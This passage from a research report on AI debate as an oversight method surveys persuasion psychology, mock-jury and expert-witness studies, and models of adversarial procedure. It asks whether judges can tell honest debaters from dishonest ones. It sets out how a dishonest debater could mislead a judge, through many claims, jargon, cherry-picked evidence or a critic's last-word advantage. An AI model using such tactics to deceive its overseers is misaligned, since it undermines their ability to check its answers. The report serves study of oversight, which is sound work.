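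Letting debaters cancel out each other's persuasion is useful only if it removes the effect of making many claims and leaves the effect of evidence. That depends on why making many claims persuades people, which Hackenburg and colleagues could not determine. Listeners may treat a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case, so an opponent with an equally long list could cancel the advantage without anyone checking the claims. Or a long list may persuade because it is more likely to contain the one claim that a particular listener finds convincing. The opponent would then have to rebut that claim, guessing which one it was unless the judge identified it.

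An opponent also doubles the amount to read, since two unrestricted speakers would give the judge some 74 claims instead of 37. An honest debater who tried to refute every false claim would soon run out of room. Debate works better if the honest side disproves one important false claim, as Bob did in the dispute over primes. The judge then has only one claim to check, but still has to decide how much that lie should count against the rest of the other side's case.

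The restricted AI's tie with the champions makes word limits look more useful. In debate training, such limits stopped critics from overwhelming the judge. The restricted AI wrote about 350 words per conversation, and the unrestricted one about 1,900. Khan and colleagues allowed each debater 450 words in total, close to the volume at which AI lost its advantage over people. The high persuasion figures for unrestricted AI therefore don't apply to debates of that length, though they are a warning about what might happen if designers relaxed the limit.

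The listeners' inability to spot false claims is more likely to carry over to debate. In a hidden-text debate, the opponent has read the same story and can dispute an invented detail. On a question about medicine or economics, the judge may see one side assert a figure and the other deny it. The judge then knows the figure is disputed, but needs something other than the denial to tell who is right.

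### Influence outside the laboratory

Participants in these experiments were paid to sit through the conversation. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, doubts that such results will translate into much influence in the world. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting people's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these obstacles to limit AI's persuasive power for the foreseeable future. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is too small to transform an election.

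When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

In a separate experiment with real money, people who talked to an AI gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who had an unrelated chat, while professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence. AI persuasion can therefore affect actions as well as opinions, at least small actions taken immediately. But this was also a paid study, and there was no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so some of them are already paying attention without being paid to, but nobody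 has yet shown that those conversations change opinions as much as the experiments did.

People are often hard to persuade because they pay little attention and the effects fade, but neither limit protects a debate judge. The judge's job is to read the arguments, so the debaters have the judge's attention from the start. The verdict also takes effect as soon as the judge gives it. If it is used as a training reward, the model learns from it even if the judge changes their mind the next day.

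## Psychology and jury research on listeners who weigh arguments

A judge can read every word of a debate without weighing the arguments. The elaboration likelihood model, a theory by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, describes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people think about the arguments and change their minds if the arguments seem good. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues that take little thought, such as the speaker's credentials or the length of the message. People tend to take the central route when they are motivated and able to think the arguments through.

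### An exam next year or in ten years

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the effect of motivation on 145 students at the University of Missouri. The students listened to a recording in favour of a compulsory final exam in their main subject. Half believed the university might introduce the exam the next year, and the other half believed it would not do so for ten years, after they had left.

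The researchers also varied the source and the strength of the arguments. Some students believed the recording came from a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor, and others believed it came from a class at a local high school. One strong argument was that such exams had reversed a fall in test scores at other universities. One weak argument was that a friend of the author's had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious job. All the recordings had the same speaker and length, and each contained eight arguments. The table shows average agreement in standard scores, where a difference of 1 is roughly one standard deviation.

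| Recording | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak arguments, school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

When the exam could affect the students, strong arguments produced about 1.1 more agreement than weak ones, and attributing the arguments to the commission produced only about 0.1 more than attributing them to the school class. When the exam couldn't affect them, the difference between strong and weak arguments shrank to about 0.3, and the difference between the sources grew to about 0.7. The evidence on sources is weaker than the evidence on arguments, because the change in the source's effect only just reached statistical significance (F = 3.92, and the threshold was about 3.91).

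The model therefore predicts that a debate judge with a stake in the verdict will pay more attention to the arguments and less to who makes them. But Petty and colleagues called an argument strong if it had mostly prompted favourable thoughts in an earlier test, whether or not it was true. A motivated judge should reject the story about the friend's job, but may still believe the claim about test scores even if the figures were invented.

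The students for whom the exam was ten years away remembered as many of the arguments as the others did, and the number a student remembered had almost no correlation with how far the student agreed. Debate experimenters often check attention by asking judges about what they have read. They can catch someone who skipped the text this way, but a judge who passes the check may still have decided by a cue rather than by weighing the arguments.

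### Distraction and time to think

A motivated listener may still be unable to concentrate. Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock found in 1976 that distraction can make a message either more or less persuasive. According to the model, distraction interrupts the listener's own thoughts about the message. Weak arguments become more persuasive because the listener thinks of fewer objections, and strong ones become less persuasive because the listener has less chance to see their merits.

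In later research, giving distracted listeners more time to consider what a message implied restored the influence of argument strength and made them rely less on how they happened to feel. A hurried debate judge should therefore distinguish less between good and bad arguments, which helps the debater with the worse ones.

This assumes that the judge could tell the arguments apart given enough time. Judges in Parrish and colleagues' two-turn experiment had five minutes per decision and still gained nothing from the arguments. A judge who doesn't know the subject may need someone to explain a point, which extra reading time won't provide.

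### Criticisms of the two routes

The line between an argument and a cue isn't always clear. Chaiken (1980) found that listeners who cared about an issue changed their opinions more after hearing six arguments than after hearing fewer, while for those who cared less, only the speaker's likability mattered. The involved listeners seem to have thought about the content, but they may only have counted the arguments, since, as Petty and colleagues pointed out, anyone can notice that a message contains many arguments without evaluating any of them. If involved listeners do only count arguments, a conscientious judge could be especially vulnerable to an AI that makes dozens of claims.

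People may also use arguments and cues together. *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues* (Stiff) reviews the research and favors a model in which mental capacity is elastic, so attending to one kind of information need not reduce attention to the other. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) proposed a single route, in which credentials and arguments are both evidence and people use whichever they find relevant and easy to interpret. These accounts fit the mystery debates at Brown University better than a two-route account does, because judges there who relied on physical evidence followed the altered style about as often as those who relied on opportunity.

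Caring about the outcome doesn't guarantee an open mind either. Johnson and Eagly argued that researchers used "involvement" to mean different things. Someone with money at stake may want the right answer, while someone whose values are at stake may want to defend a position. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* notes that even studies of people with a practical stake in the outcome have produced "somewhat unstable results". It proposes that such a stake makes people impartial only if they start out knowing little about the topic, and reports some support from two experiments. A debate judge who cares about the answer and already has views on it may therefore think hard and still be biased.

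### Rival experts on maths problems

Most of these experiments had only one speaker. Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, ran an experiment much closer to debate. They gave students, who played the jurors, maths problems from the SAT, an American university admissions test. Each problem had two possible answers and a 60-second time limit. The students gained 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and could leave a problem blank.

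For each problem, the researchers picked two other students as experts and showed them the correct answer. One expert earned money when jurors got the problem right, and the other when they got it wrong. The jurors knew this but didn't know which expert was which, and both experts could lie. In the simplest version, each expert could only name the answer they claimed was correct. In another, they could also give reasons and respond to each other, with three turns each, and the jurors read the transcript.

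The table shows estimated average earnings per problem, in cents. Jurors counted as more skilled if their SAT maths scores were above the group's median, and problems counted as hard if fewer than half of the students solved them without experts.

| What jurors had | Less skilled jurors | More skilled jurors | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Experts' answers | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
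| Experts' answers and reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Experts' answers, with a $1 fine for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |

When the experts gave reasons, jurors earned 45 cents on easy problems, as much as someone who answered every problem and got 95% right. On hard problems they earned 12 cents, equivalent to 62% right, which was no more than they earned when they heard only the experts' answers. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the reasons were too difficult to follow or that the experts ended up accusing each other of lying.

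They also conclude that reasons closed the gap between more and less skilled jurors, because the remaining gap of seven cents was not statistically significant. But the gap was also seven cents without any experts, and was statistically significant there only because the estimate was more precise. Each group earned 18 cents more with reasons than without experts, so the reasons probably helped both groups about equally and did not close the gap.

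This suggests that a judge in an AI debate benefits most on questions it can almost answer alone. However, the experts were students with little practice at explaining maths, and they chose some of their reasons from a menu the researchers had written. A good AI debater might make a hard problem easier to follow, as honest critics seem to have done for Gemini 3 Flash on the coloured-grid puzzles.

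The fine worked much better than reasons on hard problems, even though an expert who fooled all the jurors would usually gain about $5.50 and lose only $1. But someone has to know the truth to impose a fine, and debate is meant for questions where nobody does. Designers can still penalise lies about the parts they can check, such as quotations. The size of the benefit is uncertain because similar measures had erratic effects. When the researchers corrected lies half the time, jurors lost nine cents per hard problem. When they also fined experts caught lying, jurors earned 43 cents per hard problem with a $1 fine but only 14 cents with a $2 fine.

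### When experts agree, and when they can't

Hearing only the experts' answers helped jurors on hard problems because the dishonest expert sometimes told the truth. In *Nothing But the Truth*, an earlier analysis of the same experiments, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) attribute this benefit to jurors' tendency to believe the experts when both gave the same answer. When the experts exchanged reasons, they always disagreed, so the jurors had to judge the reasons themselves.

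Most debate experiments also remove agreement as a clue, because they assign the debaters opposite answers. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the proposer and critic were free to agree. Their agreement is informative only if they make different mistakes, and two copies of the same model may make the same ones.

Boudreau and McCubbins cite work cautioning that competition helps only under certain conditions, including Dennis Chong and James Druckman's 2007 research on political debate. An experiment by Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari supports this. Two equally informed people with opposing interests each reported privately to a decision-maker and could misreport at a cost. The decisions were no better than those made with a single informed person.

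This doesn't contradict the maths experiments, whose comparison group had no adviser. It resembles the comparison between debate and consultancy, except that neither side could answer the other. Together, the experiments suggest that having an opponent adds little when both sides only state their conclusions. Milgrom and Roberts reached a more favourable result for competition, but they assumed that nobody could lie.

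### Jargon and credentials in court

Jurors have reason to take a trial seriously, so if they rely on credentials, it may be because they can't follow the evidence. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, tested this with 54 mock jurors, mostly residents of the Princeton area. They watched an hour-long video of an invented lawsuit in which a man blamed his cancer on exposure at work to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. Each side called one scientist.

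The researchers made two versions of a scientist's testimony for the plaintiff. In the simple one, he said PCBs had caused liver disease in rats, mice and monkeys. In the complex one, he said they had caused "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy". Biology graduate students judged that the two versions conveyed the same information. Half the jurors heard that the scientist had outstanding credentials, and the rest heard that he had more modest ones.

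The expert witness's credentials made him more persuasive only when his testimony was complex. When the jurors could understand him, they relied mainly on what he said. Debate judges will probably also rely on cues such as credentials when the debaters use technical language, so requiring debaters to write plainly should make their arguments easier to judge on the merits.

The experiment had only 12 to 16 jurors in each group, and the case had no correct verdict. Trusting the better-qualified scientist may be sensible when a layperson can't assess the evidence. Debate judges usually can't do this, because the debaters are two copies of one model and have the same credentials. Judges may instead rely on length, confidence or jargon, which are weaker evidence of who is right.

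The video also left out cross-examination. An opponent in a debate could translate "hepatomegaly" as an enlarged liver and ask whether the dose given to the rats was realistic. The honest debater has a reason to do this if the jargon hides a weakness. But if the correct answer is the technical one, the dishonest debater can offer a simpler story, and the honest debater then has to explain the science clearly within the word limit.

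### Better judgment or more doubt

In its 1993 *Daubert* decision, the US Supreme Court treated opposing experts as a safeguard against bad science in court. The hope is that an opposing expert will help jurors tell sound testimony from flawed testimony, but the expert may instead make them doubt both.

The table uses invented figures to show the difference. Half of the testimony is sound, and a juror is right to believe that half and reject the rest.

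| Situation | Sound testimony believed | Flawed testimony believed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opposing expert | 70% | 60% | 55% |
| Opponent creates general doubt | 50% | 40% | 55% |
| Opponent teaches jurors to spot flaws | 70% | 30% | 70% |

*Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (Levett, 2005) reports three studies, involving a sexual harassment trial, research on children's suggestibility and a murder trial. A conventional opposing expert mostly made people sceptical of all the expert testimony, without making them better at judging its quality. Improved versions of the safeguard showed some promise but needed more testing.

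In a related mock trial, the defence expert's research was either sound or flawed, and some jurors also heard a prosecution expert. Those jurors were more likely to vote guilty, even when the defence expert's research was sound. Having the prosecution expert criticise the defence expert's methods made no difference.

In another mock trial, with 155 jurors, more jurors voted not guilty when a defence expert explained the limits of invalid testimony about hair samples. That was the desired result, but general doubt would have produced the same votes because the prosecution's hair evidence was always invalid. The experiment therefore can't show that jurors had learned to tell good forensic evidence from bad.

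Judging from these trials, a critic in AI debate may make a judge reject more answers without making the judge more accurate. Counting right and wrong solutions separately, as Elasky and colleagues did, can show whether this has happened. On their coding problems, a critic made Qwen3.5-35B accept far fewer wrong solutions without rejecting more right ones, which is the pattern in the last row of the table. But in one of the training experiments, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions as the critic got better at winning.

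The courtroom results may be worse than debate results because jurors can't easily test a claim about research methods. A juror who has never heard of a control group learns only that the two experts disagree, while a debate judge who can trace through a program using the critic's example, or see a verified quotation, can find out which side is right. However, a juror who disbelieves both experts can still rely on the rest of the evidence and the burden of proof. A debate judge who believes neither side and has no other evidence can only guess between the two assigned answers.

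### Intuition among professional judges

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) argue in *Blinking on the Bench* that even trial judges mostly decide by intuition and only sometimes override it by deliberating. They gave judges a short test whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the judges had to say when it covered half the lake. Many people think of 24 days, but the answer is 47, because the patch doubles on the last day.

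Mass Law Blog reports that 31% of the judges got all three questions wrong and 15% got all three right. The blog objects that this may show only that lawyers are bad at maths, and that legal analysis is a different skill. But the judges made similar errors on legal questions. According to ABA Journal's *Judges Flunk Story Problem Test, Showing Intuitive Decision-Making*, they relied on intuition when they awarded damages or assessed statistical evidence, and absurd settlement demands and irrelevant figures influenced them. A decade later, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) reviewed a wide range of studies in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* and again concluded that judges rely heavily on intuition.

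Professional experience alone therefore probably won't protect a debate judge from a misleading first figure. The Brown study also found that experience gave no measurable protection, but it relied on self-reports, whereas these judges were clearly experienced. However, they answered without an opponent to correct them. A debater could point out that if the pads had covered half the lake on day 24, they would have covered all of it on day 25, and most people would accept that at once. An absurd settlement demand is harder to counter, because a judge may know that the number is meaningless and still award more money after hearing it.

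Guthrie and colleagues recommend giving judges more time, training, feedback and checklists, and having them write opinions. These are reasonable proposals for human debate judges too, but researchers would have to test them. Judges can also use written reasons to justify a verdict they have already reached. AI judges in Kenton and colleagues' experiments did no better when they had to reason step by step before deciding.

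### Opposing parties or a neutral investigator

Some courts use an adversarial procedure, in which the parties gather the evidence and argue before a judge or jury, while others use an inquisitorial one, in which the judge investigates. The AI equivalent of an inquisitorial procedure would be a judge who questions a single model, or searches the sources, instead of listening to two debaters.

Shin, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared the two procedures mathematically and found the adversarial one better, even when the arbitrator was on average as well informed as the parties. One advantage is that the arbitrator can rule against a party that was more likely to have evidence but produces none. This suggests that debate could help even a judge who has the source text, but Parrish and colleagues' judges had the text and gained nothing from the arguments. Shin's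 arbitrator always draws the right conclusion from what each party reports or withholds, which those judges could hardly do with a few minutes per story.

Adversarial procedure can mislead a court when the parties choose which evidence to show. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, assumed that an adversarial court compares the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, while an ideal inquisitor averages all the evidence found. Suppose five studies have scores of −3, −3, −2, −1 and 4, where positive numbers favour the plaintiff. The average is −1, so the inquisitor rules for the defendant. In the adversarial court, the plaintiff presents the 4 and the defendant presents a −3. The 4 is further from zero, so the plaintiff wins because of one unusual study.

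Neither procedure was always better in their model, because the parties know more about the case than a neutral investigator does. A debate judge who sees only each side's best evidence should therefore ask how typical that evidence is. Asking this matters more for medical questions, where a debater can nearly always find one favourable study, than for questions about a story, where a single sentence can settle what happened.

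Block, Parker and colleagues compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedures with real people in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2010), and which procedure did better depended on who held the information. An opponent who suspects that the other side is hiding something can press for it. If only one side knows that a fact exists, the opponent doesn't know to ask about it, and a neutral investigator may have a better chance of finding it. In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (2000), Block and Parker examined what happens when the decisive fact never comes out, and whether decision-makers under the two procedures treat its absence differently, as Shin's theory predicts.

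In hidden-text debate, both debaters can read the full text, so the honest one can expose anything the other leaves out. Copies of one model also have the same general knowledge. Debate should therefore work best in that setting, and worst when one debater has run an experiment or searched a database and the other can't see the results. In that case, the judge should demand the full results rather than wait for the opponent to object. Neither procedure helps with an obfuscated argument, because the flaw is hidden from both debaters and a neutral investigator would have to find it without help.

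Giving one side the chance to attack can also make verdicts worse. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi modelled a court in which one party may test the other's evidence to show that the other party withheld something. Without appropriate safeguards, this led to worse decisions. A critic who speaks last in an AI debate has a similar advantage. Letting the other side respond is an obvious safeguard. In the Google DeepMind training experiment, a reply from the proposer made the weakened judge more reliable but made no difference with the normal judge.
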